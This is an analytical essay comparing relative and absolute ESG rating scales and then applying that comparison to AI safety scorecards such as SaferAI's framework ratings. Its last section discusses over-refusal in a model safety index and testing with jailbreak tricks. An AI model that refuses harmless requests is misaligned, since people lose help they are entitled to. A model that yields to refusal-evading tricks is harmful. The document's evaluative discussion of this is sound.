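The model by Edmans and colleagues only partly supports relative grades, although their 2022 abstract described the conditional strategy as holding a harmful company if it is "best-in-class". The model has a single company, so there are no peers to compare it with. The investor rewards the company for taking a particular action, which a practice standard could also do. Edmans and colleagues note that, with several companies, "best-in-class" would have to mean those whose harm had fallen most, rather than those with the lowest level of harm. An industry-relative grade that favours the cleanest steelmaker would often reward a company that was already clean.

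The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has a "Sustainability Improvers" label for funds that invest in companies with the potential to become sustainable. The fund must measure those companies against an absolute standard, so holding the cleanest company in a dirty industry isn't enough (Powell, 2026, *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*).

Rewarding improvement also carries a risk. The University of Rochester's *When socially responsible investing backfires* (2025) describes a study suggesting that responsible investors may unintentionally give polluting companies a reason to delay going green.

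### How high-emission and low-emission companies respond

In the model, exclusion reduces harm by raising the company's cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that a higher cost of capital can also make a company dirtier. Cleaner equipment usually costs a lot now and pays off over many years. A company that pays more for capital gives less weight to distant returns, so it may keep its old equipment.

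According to Powell's summary, Hartzmark and Shue studied companies listed in the United States from 2002 to 2020. Each year, they sorted the companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of sales. Emissions in the dirtiest group were on average 257 times those in the cleanest. When a dirty company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by about 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales. Other ways of measuring the cost of capital gave increases of four to five tonnes. The clean companies showed no statistically significant response, probably because they had little left to cut.

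A hypothetical example from Hartzmark and Shue supports choosing the better company within each industry over avoiding dirty industries altogether. They imagine a dirty and a clean company, each with sales of 35 billion dollars, where sustainable investors have opened a gap of one percentage point between their costs of capital. If the two are in different industries, total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes, because few customers will switch from, say, cement to software. If they compete in the same industry, emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes, because customers can move to the cleaner company.

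However, both effects are small. The two companies together emit about 46 million tonnes, so the changes are a rise of roughly 0.18% and a fall of 0.04%. The study was also a working paper that had not been peer reviewed when Powell described it.

Investors may not be able to create such a gap. Powell also reports a model by Berk and van Binsbergen in which divestment raises the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. An effect that small would reduce the estimate of 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales to less than 0.03 tonnes. In their model, 84% of investors would have to hold only clean shares to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point. Other estimates are much higher. Edmans and colleagues cite a study by Zerbib in which exclusion raised returns on the excluded shares by 2.79% a year. The cases for exclusion and for holding the best company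 in each industry both depend heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

Hartzmark and Shue also criticise investors for looking at percentage cuts in emissions. In their example, the dirty company emits 1,309 tonnes per million dollars of sales and the clean one emits five. The clean company would save 2.5 tonnes by halving its emissions, while the dirty one would save 13 by cutting its emissions by 1%. A rater that rewards percentage improvements would give the clean company the better grade, even though the dirty one cut more tonnes.

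### Shared shocks and shared slackness

Economists have a more general argument for comparing rivals. A company's results depend partly on its own efforts and partly on events that affect the whole industry, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart. For example, a 4% rise in a gas company's emissions during a cold winter looks less bad if its competitors' emissions rose by 10%.

Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, worked out when such comparisons help. A simplified version treats a company's score as a sum:

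Score = own effort + industry-wide shock + own luck

Subtracting the average score of the industry gives:

Relative score = (own effort − average effort) + (own luck − average luck)

A relative score removes shocks that hit the whole industry, so it is a fairer measure of what the company's managers did. Holmström showed that this is the only reason to make the comparison. If companies face no shared uncertainty, a rival's results carry no information about a manager's effort, and including them only adds the rival's luck to the manager's score.

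The same subtraction removes any effort the companies have in common. If every gas company stops checking its pipes for leaks, average effort falls as much as each company's own effort, so no relative score changes.

Comparison can still give companies a reason to stop being careless. Andrei Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, considered a regulator who sets prices for local monopolies but doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. He proposed paying each company according to the average costs of the others. Suppose three water companies each spend 100 and receive 100. If one cuts its costs to 90, it still receives 100 and keeps the difference. The other two now receive only 95 each, so they have to cut their costs too. In Shleifer's model, this continues until every company is efficient. He warned that the scheme fails if the companies collude, because they can all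 keep spending 100 and receiving 100.

ESG grades are a weak version of this scheme. The water company keeps everything it saves, whereas a company that improves its ESG grade gets an uncertain and perhaps tiny reduction in its cost of capital. If being the first to improve costs more than it brings in, all the companies can stay careless without colluding. Shleifer's regulator also sees each company's costs in money and would notice if they stopped falling, while the reader of a letter grade has no equivalent figure.

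Removing shared shocks is also less appropriate when a grade is meant to show how dangerous a company is. If a new kind of cyberattack makes every chemical plant more likely to explode, it would be unfair to blame one plant's manager. But people living nearby are still in more danger, and a grade that filters out the attack's effect doesn't show that.

### Whether ratings change what companies do

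This matters only if companies respond to their grades. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred companies and their environmental ratings from KLD. KLD had begun rating many companies for the first time, so the study could compare them with others. Newly rated companies that received poor ratings improved their environmental performance more than the rest, especially if they had cheap ways to do so or expected to gain more from it. This is the best evidence here that a bad grade can change conduct. But KLD didn't grade on a curve; Berg and colleagues describe it as recording whether a company had particular strengths and weaknesses.

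In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, Florian Berg, Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel examined what happened after MSCI changed companies' industry-relative letter grades. Funds with an ESG strategy reduced their holdings after a downgrade and increased them after an upgrade. Share prices fell over the long run after downgrades and responded more slowly and weakly to upgrades. The companies did not significantly change their capital spending, and they adjusted their practices only in governance. This fits Bloomberg's list of reasons for upgrades, many of which were policies that a company can adopt without building or closing anything.

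MSCI's letter grades may also change too slowly to reward a company that improves. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* describes evidence that the firm's review committees often adjusted companies' scores to keep their grades from changing. MSCI rejects the claim, replying that the researchers couldn't fully reconstruct its scores, that committees review changes only in limited and defined cases, and that many of its ratings change every year. The last point is weak evidence against the claim, since even more ratings might have changed without the committees.

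Pressure from shareholders may do more than the letter grade. Powell reports a study by Lowry, Wang and Wei of American ESG funds between 2013 and 2020. The study compared funds whose managers stood to earn substantially more if the companies they held did well with funds whose managers did not. Analysts from the first group's firms were 54% more likely to ask about environmental or social matters on a company's earnings call, a rise from 6.5% to about 10%. After a shock to fund flows in 2016, on-site emissions fell at companies in which those funds held unusually large stakes, but the other ESG funds' companies showed no significant change.

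Companies can also improve a rating without reducing any harm. Duchin, Gao and Xu followed 1,105 polluting American plants that companies sold between 2000 and 2020. The sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160% of the sample average, but toxic pollution from the plants did not detectably fall under their new owners, who tended to face less public scrutiny. An absolute score for each company wouldn't have revealed this either, because the seller did pollute less after the sale. Detecting it would have required measuring pollution at the plants after they changed owners.

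## How ESG scoring is done in absolute terms

A rater that doesn't compare a company with its industry needs another standard. Morningstar Sustainalytics uses its analysts' estimates of risk, and ISS ESG uses goals that governments agreed at the United Nations. The European Union (EU) and Norway's sovereign wealth fund rule out certain products. Some climate targets start from a limit on global warming.

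### Adding up unmanaged risk

Sustainalytics gives companies points for risk, so a low score is good. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) sets out the method as it stood in December 2024. For each issue that matters to a company's business, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Analysts score the exposure of the company's subindustry, usually from 2 to 10.
2. They multiply that score by the company's "beta", which is above 1 if the company is more exposed than its subindustry's average and below 1 if it is less exposed.
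3. They work out how much of this exposure a company could manage at all. The share is fixed for each subindustry and lies between 30% and 100%.
4. They multiply the manageable part by the company's management score, a percentage based on its policies, results and controversies.
5. They subtract the managed risk from the exposure.

In one line:

Unmanaged risk = exposure × (1 − manageable share × management score)

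In Sustainalytics' example, multiplying a subindustry exposure of 6 by a beta of 1.35 gives a company exposure of 8.1. The company could manage 90% of that, but its management score is only 31.9%, so 5.8 points remain. Even perfect management would leave 0.8 points. The *ESG Risk Ratings Issuer Backgrounder* uses tobacco to explain this unmanageable risk, since cigarette makers can't fully eliminate the health risks of their products.

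The company's final score is the sum of its unmanaged risk across all issues. The scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, though 95% of scores are below 50. The risk bands in Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating Summary Report* (2021) are negligible (0–10), low (10–20), medium (20–30), high (30–40) and severe (40 and above).

MSCI's formula gave the invented cigarette maker an A and the invented software company a BB, but under absolute scoring the software company does better. Both again have a management score of 50%. The governance exposures are the ones Sustainalytics uses for every listed company, and the shares of risk counted as manageable are invented.

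| Issue | Cigarette maker | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Higher exposure | Product safety: exposure 10, half of it manageable, 7.5 unmanaged | Data security: exposure 6, all manageable, 3.0 unmanaged |
| Lower exposure | Supply chain labour: exposure 8, all manageable, 4.0 unmanaged | Staff development: exposure 4, all manageable, 2.0 unmanaged |
| Governance | Exposure 9, all manageable, 4.5 unmanaged | Exposure 9, all manageable, 4.5 unmanaged |
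| Total unmanaged risk | 16.0 | 9.5 |

(Real totals tend to be higher because companies have more issues. The specimen chipmaker in the 2021 report has a total exposure of 46.9, against 27 for this cigarette maker.)

Sustainalytics doesn't rescale these totals to fit an industry's range. If the management score of every software company fell from 50% to 40%, this company's total would rise to 11.4 and its risk rating would go from negligible to low. Under MSCI's method, an industry-wide decline would have little effect on the letter ratings after the next reset.

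Events outside a company's control can also raise its risk exposure. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Sustainalytics added a risk based on the percentage of a company's assets in Ukraine. An event of this kind adds 6 or 8 points to exposure if it is serious enough. If such an event hit a whole industry, comparing companies with their peers would largely hide its effect.

The scale is absolute in the sense that 25 points are meant to indicate the same risk at a bank as at an oil company, but the scores still depend partly on comparison with peers. Sustainalytics adjusts the betas so that they average 1 within each subindustry. If exposure rose equally at every cigarette maker, the betas would not show it, and the increase would appear only when analysts revised the subindustry's score, which they review once a year. A few of the indicators also measure relative performance.

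Like MSCI's grades, the points measure financial risk to the company. Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* (2025) defines the lowest band as a negligible risk of material financial impacts on enterprise value, which is roughly what the company's shares and debt are worth. A cigarette maker therefore faces more of this risk where smokers often win lawsuits than where they can't sue, even if its customers die at the same rate.

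Sustainalytics partly bridges this gap by assuming that the world is moving to a more sustainable economy, so companies that manage these issues well should be worth more in the long run. The link between managing these issues well and company value is weak where governments don't tax or restrict a harmful product.

A point of unmanaged risk is also hard to check because it is neither a sum of money nor a probability. Experts on each sector may adjust the exposure scores, so readers have to trust that a 7 from the bank experts means the same as a 7 from the oil experts.

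An investor who buys a fund may not see the absolute score. The fund rating described in Morningstar's *The ESG Risk Ratings for Funds* (2025) assesses a fund's risks "in comparison to similar funds". Morningstar owns Sustainalytics, so the same group scores companies on a fixed scale and then grades the funds that hold them relative to their peers.

### Scoring the product

According to ISS ESG's reply to Aegon, a company's products count towards its overall grade. Analysts estimate the share of the company's net sales from products that help or obstruct the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as health, poverty and clean energy. The better or worse the products are, the more they count towards the overall grade. Their weight can reach 50% for companies with sustainable products and few risks along their value chain.

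ISS ESG gives its top status, "Prime", to companies that meet a fixed standard on products and operations combined. In March 2021, none of the 16 tobacco companies it rated had this status. ISS ESG withheld it from Imperial Brands partly because the company had no strategy for moving to less harmful products.

One would expect an absolute standard to give that result, but the result doesn't prove that the standard is well chosen. A rater that ranked every company in the world by the harm its products do would also put tobacco companies near the bottom. The UN goals don't specify how many cigarettes a responsible company may sell, so the rater has to decide what counts as obstructing a goal, how much weight to give it and where to set the threshold.

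An absolute threshold can still differ between industries. For example, a rater might ask more of every cigarette maker than of any software company because cigarettes do more damage.

However, share of sales is a weak measure of harm. At similar prices, a conglomerate with 100 billion euros in sales, 5% of it from cigarettes, sells five times as many cigarettes as a company with 1 billion euros in sales, all of it from cigarettes. The smaller company still looks worse by this measure.

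### Drawing a line at a product

An exclusion rule avoids the problem of weighting, because a company that sells an excluded product is ruled out however good its labour practices are.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2020) contains a detailed set of such rules. It governs "Paris-aligned Benchmarks", which are share and bond indices that claim to follow the Paris Agreement on climate change. Anyone who runs an index under that label has to leave out the following companies, among others:

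| Business | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Growing or producing tobacco | Any involvement |
| Controversial weapons | Any involvement |
| Coal | 1% or more of revenue |
| Oil | 10% or more of revenue |
| Gas | 50% or more of revenue |
| Electricity that causes more than 100 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour | 50% or more of revenue |

(The cut-offs are those of the original text from July 2020. The EU has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 19 January 2026.)

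The index provider must also exclude any company that it finds has violated the UN Global Compact principles or the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. This rule concerns conduct, and applying it takes more judgement than checking a revenue figure.

The cut-offs for fossil fuels draw on scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, in which warming stays at about 1.5 °C. In those scenarios, coal use falls by between 57% and 99% from 2020 to 2050, and oil use by between 9% and 93%. The change in gas use ranges from an 88% fall to an 85% rise, with a median fall of 40%, because gas can replace coal for a while. The scenarios are therefore a reason to be strictest on coal and most lenient on gas, but they don't explain why the limit for oil is 10% of revenue rather than 5% or 20%.

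Revenue shares can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose a company earns 9 billion of its 100 billion euros in revenue from oil. If the oil price rises by 20% and nothing else changes, oil's share becomes 10.6% and the company is excluded, even though it is selling no more oil than before. It could become eligible again by buying a supermarket chain, because the added revenue would lower oil's share.

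Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, excluded tobacco producers in 2010. In 2016 it adopted a rule against mining and power companies that get 30% or more of their revenue from thermal coal, the kind burned in power stations. Large, diversified mining groups could stay below that share while still mining a lot of coal, so in 2019 Norway added absolute limits of 20 million tonnes of thermal coal mined a year or 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. The fund excluded Glencore the following year, although coal brought in far less than 30% of its revenue.

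An exclusion rule doesn't distinguish between companies on the same side of the line. A mining group that digs up 19 million tonnes of coal stays within the limit on quantity, and so does one that digs up none.

### Total harm and harm per unit

Norway's 30% coal rule measures coal relative to the size of the company, while its limit of 20 million tonnes is the same for every company. Climate targets also take these two forms, because a company can promise to reduce its total emissions or its emissions per unit of output.

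Consider an invented cement maker that expands while cleaning up its kilns:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement produced | 10 million tonnes | 15 million tonnes | +50% |
| CO2 per tonne of cement | 700 kg | 560 kg | −20% |
| Total CO2 | 7.0 million tonnes | 8.4 million tonnes | +20% |

The cement maker can truthfully report that it has cut its emissions per tonne by a fifth, but it now does more damage to the climate because its output has grown by 50%. If output grows by a fraction g, total emissions fall only if emissions per unit fall by more than g/(1 + g). To reduce its total emissions, the company would have had to cut its emissions per tonne by more than a third.

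Total emissions can also mislead. If the extra 5 million tonnes of cement replaced cement from a rival that emits 900 kg per tonne, the rival's emissions fell by 4.5 million tonnes, and the two companies together emit 3.1 million tonnes less than before. Emissions per tonne are useful for judging who should make the cement. Judging whether the world is staying within a limit requires adding up every company's total emissions, including those of newcomers.

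Paris-aligned share indices rely mainly on emissions intensity, which the European Commission defines as tonnes of greenhouse gas per million euros of enterprise value. Enterprise value here means the value of a company's shares and debt, without subtracting its cash. The stated reason for using intensity is that it allows comparison between sectors, but a rising share price can make a company look cleaner even when its emissions rise. For example, a company worth 10 billion euros that emits 1 million tonnes has an intensity of 100. If its emissions rise by 5% and its value by 20%, its intensity falls to 87.5.

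The regulation corrects for part of this by dividing each company's value by the average growth in value across the index. If the average company also gained 20%, the intensity in this example would be 105, which shows the increase. If only this company's value rose, the intensity would stay at 87.5.

For bonds from companies without listed shares, the regulation requires targets for total emissions instead, because there may be no market value to divide by.

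Each of these numbers also depends on which emissions it includes. For an oil company, Scope 1 covers emissions from its own operations, Scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 includes those from the fuel its customers burn. The Commission warned that using only Scopes 1 and 2 could give "counterintuitive results" and phased in Scope 3 over four years, starting with energy and mining.

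### Targets that start from an outside limit

The intensity of a Paris-aligned index must also fall by at least 7% a year on average. The Commission bases this rate on the IPCC's 1.5 °C scenario, not on what other indices achieve. The cuts compound, so after ten years the intensity must be about 52% below its starting level (1 − 0.93^10). Few ESG standards have such a definite consequence for missing a target. An index loses the label if it misses the target and doesn't make up for it the next year, or if it misses the target three times in ten years.

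Other parts of the regulation are relative. The index's intensity must be at least 50% below that of the market from which it selects companies, so if the market's intensity doubled, the index's permitted intensity under this requirement would double too. The 7% rule would still constrain the index, because it compares the index with its own past. A share index must also give high-impact sectors, such as mining, manufacturing and transport, at least as much weight as they have in the market. This prevents the index provider from meeting the target just by replacing manufacturers with software companies, and it means investors keep their votes at the companies that most need to change.

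Even so, the provider could meet the target by replacing one cement maker with a cleaner one. The index's intensity would fall without any company reducing its emissions.

Setting a target for an individual company starts with a limit on global warming. Warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, so a temperature limit implies a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit. In 2021 the IPCC put the budget at 400 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5 °C, or 500 billion for a 50% chance. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. Scientists can estimate the budget for each probability, but people have to decide how much risk of exceeding the limit to accept.

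They also have to decide how to divide the carbon budget among companies. Suppose two cement makers each produce 10 million tonnes of cement a year, and their output stays the same. The dirtier one emits 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the cleaner one 6 million, but the budget allows them a combined 9 million in a future year.

| How to divide the 9 million tonnes | Dirtier company | Cleaner company | Total |
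|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by the same percentage | 5.4 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Both get the same emissions per tonne of cement | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Each uses the rule that suits it better | 5.4 | 4.5 | 9.9 |

Equal percentage cuts are simple, and a company can work out its target from its own records. But they give the largest allowance to whichever company polluted most in the base year, and none to a company that didn't exist then. An equal limit on emissions per tonne rewards the company that cleaned up early. It may be too strict for a company with old kilns, and it keeps total emissions within the budget only if output doesn't grow faster than planned. If both companies in the example expanded by half, they would still meet the target per tonne but would emit 13.5 million tonnes.

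Neither rule accounts for history or need, and the carbon budget doesn't determine how much weight either should get. Companies in rich countries have already used up much of the atmosphere's capacity, which is an argument for giving them less of what remains. A country that is still building its first sewers and hospitals has a stronger claim to emissions from cement than one that is replacing its car parks.

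The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, has accepted versions of both rules in the table. Its 2021 net-zero standard let companies either cut their total emissions by at least 4.2% of the base-year level each year or, in industries such as cement and steel, move towards a common level of emissions per tonne. The last row of the table shows the danger of letting companies choose between the rules, since both companies can say their target is based on science even though together they exceed the limit by 10%.

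### What EU law requires raters to disclose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) requires ESG raters to publish, on their websites and in an EU database, "information on whether the rating is expressed in absolute or relative value" (Annex III, point 1(j)). Under point 1(f), they must also disclose whether a rating covers financial risk, impact or both, and the proportion of each if it covers both.

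Article 4 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026) requires raters to explain what each rating category means. If the rating is relative, they must say whether the comparison is with an industry, a geographical area, a peer group or something else, and describe it. Article 3 requires a description of the risks or impacts covered. For example, if a cigarette maker's A is relative to other tobacco companies and covers only financial risk, the rater must disclose both facts.

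When the European Union regulated ESG raters, it chose not to interfere with their methods, on the grounds that a variety of methods serves different users and promotes competition. The regulation's preamble encourages raters to cover both risk and impact but leaves the decision to them. It also mentions whether a rating is absolute or relative as an example of a limitation that raters should disclose, so it doesn't treat either kind of scale as the correct one.

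Annex III puts the explanation on the rater's website, so it may not reach people who see a letter grade elsewhere. Some ratings also don't fit well under either "absolute" or "relative", so the explanation of the categories will often be more informative than the label. MSCI, for example, grades governance on a fixed scale before it adjusts the overall score to the industry, and Sustainalytics calculates betas within subindustries before it adds up the points.

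For absolute ratings, the most useful disclosures may be those that explain where the standard comes from. Raters must disclose whether and how their methods are based on scientific evidence, and whether an environmental rating takes the goals of the Paris Agreement into account.

Raters already operating in the EU generally have until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, and may continue working while they wait for a decision. Non-profit organisations that publish ESG ratings for free and for non-commercial purposes are exempt, but the preamble contains a request that they follow the transparency requirements where they can.

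## How AI scorecards set their scales

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of expert reviewers grades each company in six areas, using many kinds of evidence. SaferAI judges a company only on its safety framework, its published policy on which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in October 2025. The companies had published them to meet commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same commitments but had not published a framework.

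### Criteria from older industries

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from the way industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk, and adapted them to AI. They fall into four groups, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is close to the limit.
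- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and measures against losing control of a model.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that staff follow the policy.

SaferAI's graders give each criterion one of seven marks from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. SaferAI then averages the marks, weighted by its own judgement of each criterion's importance.

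On security measures, for example, Amazon got the highest score, 74%, for nearly three pages of detail, including the names of encryption standards. xAI got 0% because its framework said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

The graders also give more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", which is debatable. A company still learning to manage a new kind of risk has good reasons to avoid firm commitments, and Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to guide the company's own staff. It is less suitable for a framework meant to let outsiders hold the company to its commitments, which is the purpose SaferAI's criteria favour.

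A company's score should stay the same when its rivals rewrite their frameworks, because the checklists don't change. Rivals can affect its score only through the graders' judgement. Two researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and when a company updated its framework during the study, SaferAI rechecked the other companies' scores.

With a fixed checklist, readers can also see when a framework gets weaker. xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions during the study, and both lost points on several criteria. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but it left this commitment out of the August version. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), but in the next version it wrote that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. Neither company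 clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

### Low scores on a demanding standard

The twelve scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups.

Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational, and say that it describes neither current practice nor necessarily what companies can achieve today. One could object that the standard is unfair to an industry that has only just begun writing such policies, because nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, often after accidents. But if a mistake with AI could do irreversible damage, developers may not get the chance to learn from accidents in the same way. A stronger objection is that good risk management for AI may require methods that no other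 industry has, so a company could score well and still be unprepared.

Readers can't tell from a percentage alone how much is enough. SaferAI's first ratings used a scale from 0 to 5, on which a grade above 4 meant "strong" risk management, and every company was far from it, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. SaferAI had switched to 65 criteria and percentages by July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that companies were still far from strong practices. The two scales measure somewhat different things, but 4 out of 5 would be 80%, more than twice Anthropic's score on the newer scale.

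### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculates what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on every criterion. It takes the highest score on each of the 65 criteria and averages those scores with the usual weights. The result, which SaferAI calls the peer ceiling, is 54%.

| | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
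| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The ceiling is well above any one company's score because different companies lead on different criteria. Anthropic has the highest score for governance, for example, but it gets 0% for having a management committee on AI risk, while G42, an Emirati company, gets 90%. Anthropic gets 25% for internal auditing, compared with 50% for Microsoft.

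The ceiling divides a company's shortfall into the points it could gain by copying its peers and the points that no existing framework shows how to earn. Microsoft scored 18% overall. It could gain 36 points by copying its peers, but it would still be 46 points short of full marks, and a best-in-class rater would ignore that remaining gap.

On some criteria, even the best company scores zero. SaferAI rates companies on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve got 0%. A best-in-class rater, which compares companies with each other, would have to rank all twelve equal first.

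Stelling and colleagues suggest the two parts of the shortfall may have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them if they wanted to. This would explain why the ceiling for governance is so far above the median. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to measure some of the risks or how well the safeguards against them work.

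The ceiling is a relative number. It rises when a company beats the previous best score on a criterion, and it can fall if a company with a top score withdraws its framework. An earlier version of the study put it at 52%. Companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) set the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. These other companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI helped write the framework of one of them, G42, which came third overall and set the ceiling on several criteria. The study discloses this, but G42's scores still need a closer check.

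### Written promises and actual conduct

SaferAI grades what companies have written, and they may behave better or worse than that. xAI's framework contained a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and test results. A company with careful staff but a thin policy would score too low.

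SaferAI also checks whether a framework describes a process without judging the quality of that process. A company could earn points for defining the level of capability that triggers extra safeguards, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also earn points for describing outside audits and then hire auditors with little expertise or independence. The scale's description is misleading because it refers to "exemplary" implementation at 100%, but SaferAI has no way to observe implementation.

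Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3, which removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it explained its reasons at length. The old score doesn't indicate how the new policy would do on the same criteria.

### The same scores marked on a curve

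SaferAI's scores can show how much difference the choice of scale makes. The table below is an illustration, not a rating that anyone has published. The left-hand letters come from treating SaferAI's percentages as scores out of 10, so that 34% becomes 3.4, and applying MSCI's bands. The right-hand letters come from first rescaling the scores to the group's own range, as a best-in-class rater would:

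Position in the group = 10 × (score − 8) / (34 − 8)

| Company | SaferAI's score | Letter on the fixed scale | Position in the group | Letter on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | BB | 10.0 | AAA |
| OpenAI | 33% | BB | 9.6 | AAA |
| G42 | 24% | B | 6.2 | A |
| Meta | 21% | B | 5.0 | BBB |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | B | 4.6 | BBB |
| Microsoft | 18% | B | 3.8 | BB |
| Amazon | 18% | B | 3.8 | BB |
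| xAI | 16% | B | 3.1 | BB |
| NVIDIA | 16% | B | 3.1 | BB |
| Magic | 11% | CCC | 1.2 | CCC |
| Naver | 10% | CCC | 0.8 | CCC |
| Cohere | 8% | CCC | 0.0 | CCC |

On the fixed scale, no company gets a grade above BB. On the curve, Anthropic and OpenAI both get the top grade, although their frameworks earned only about a third of the available points. Nine of the twelve letter grades are higher on the curve, and none is lower. The companies are in the same order in both versions.

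A company's letter on the curve also depends on which other companies are in the group. If SaferAI had included the six companies that committed to publishing a framework but didn't, and had given each of them 0%, the bottom of the range would have fallen from 8% to 0%. Nine of the original twelve companies would then have received a higher letter on the curve, while no letter would have changed on the fixed scale. Google DeepMind would have gone from BBB to A on the curve, and Magic, a small American developer, from CCC to BB.

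The illustration simplifies MSCI's method in ways that make the curve look more generous. MSCI does not set an industry's maximum below 6 out of 10. If a rater also applied that limit and kept the minimum at 0.8, Anthropic's 3.4 would become a 5.0, and both Anthropic and OpenAI would get a BBB instead of an AAA. But MSCI chose the limit for its own weighted averages, and there is no particular reason to think it suits SaferAI's criteria.

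The left-hand letters need some caution too. MSCI calls a BB "average", which makes sense for a position within an industry but not for 34% on a checklist. The letters show how far a grade can move when only the scale changes, not which grade a company deserves.

### Companies, policies and models

Other scorecards also use fixed standards, but they differ in what they grade and in what earns full marks.

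| Scorecard | What it grades | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | Companies' safety frameworks | 65 criteria from high-risk industries |
| GovAI's rubric | Companies' safety frameworks | Seven criteria, each graded from A to F |
| Leverhulme Centre's scorecard | Companies' policies | 42 policies from a UK government document |
| AI Safety Index | Companies | Experts' standards in six areas |
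| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Models | Correct responses to harmful and harmless requests |

The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice between relative and absolute scoring. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published a scorecard based on *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which the UK government issued in October 2023. It found that no company met more than 82% of the practices. Readers can't compare that 82% with the 34% on SaferAI's scorecard to tell whether the industry's policies got better or worse, because the two organisations asked for different things. The Leverhulme Centre also published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

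The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published a rubric for others to use. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Grades run from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The paper suggests assigning them through a survey, an audit or a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. Stelling and colleagues note that the paper doesn't apply the rubric to any company.

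A gold standard could be an absolute measure if its indicators are clear enough. But experts who have never seen an excellent framework may be tempted to give an A to the best one they know. They would then be grading on a curve, even though nobody intended it. SaferAI's detailed checklists and published reasons make this less likely, because readers can look up which elements a framework lacked.

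Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, grades the models instead of their developers. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines five sets of tests. The tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects. Some also use common tricks for getting around refusals.

Both halves are necessary because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. Suppose that correct refusals count twice as much as correct answers in an ordinary weighted average. A model that refused every request would get 67 out of 100, since it would handle all the harmful requests correctly and none of the harmless ones. A model that handled 90% of each correctly would get 90. The real index also gives more weight to refusals, and its scale is absolute.

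The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that its industry partners identified as most concerning. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, helped produce the list of risks that accompanies the index. An absolute standard can still reflect the preferences of the companies it applies to.

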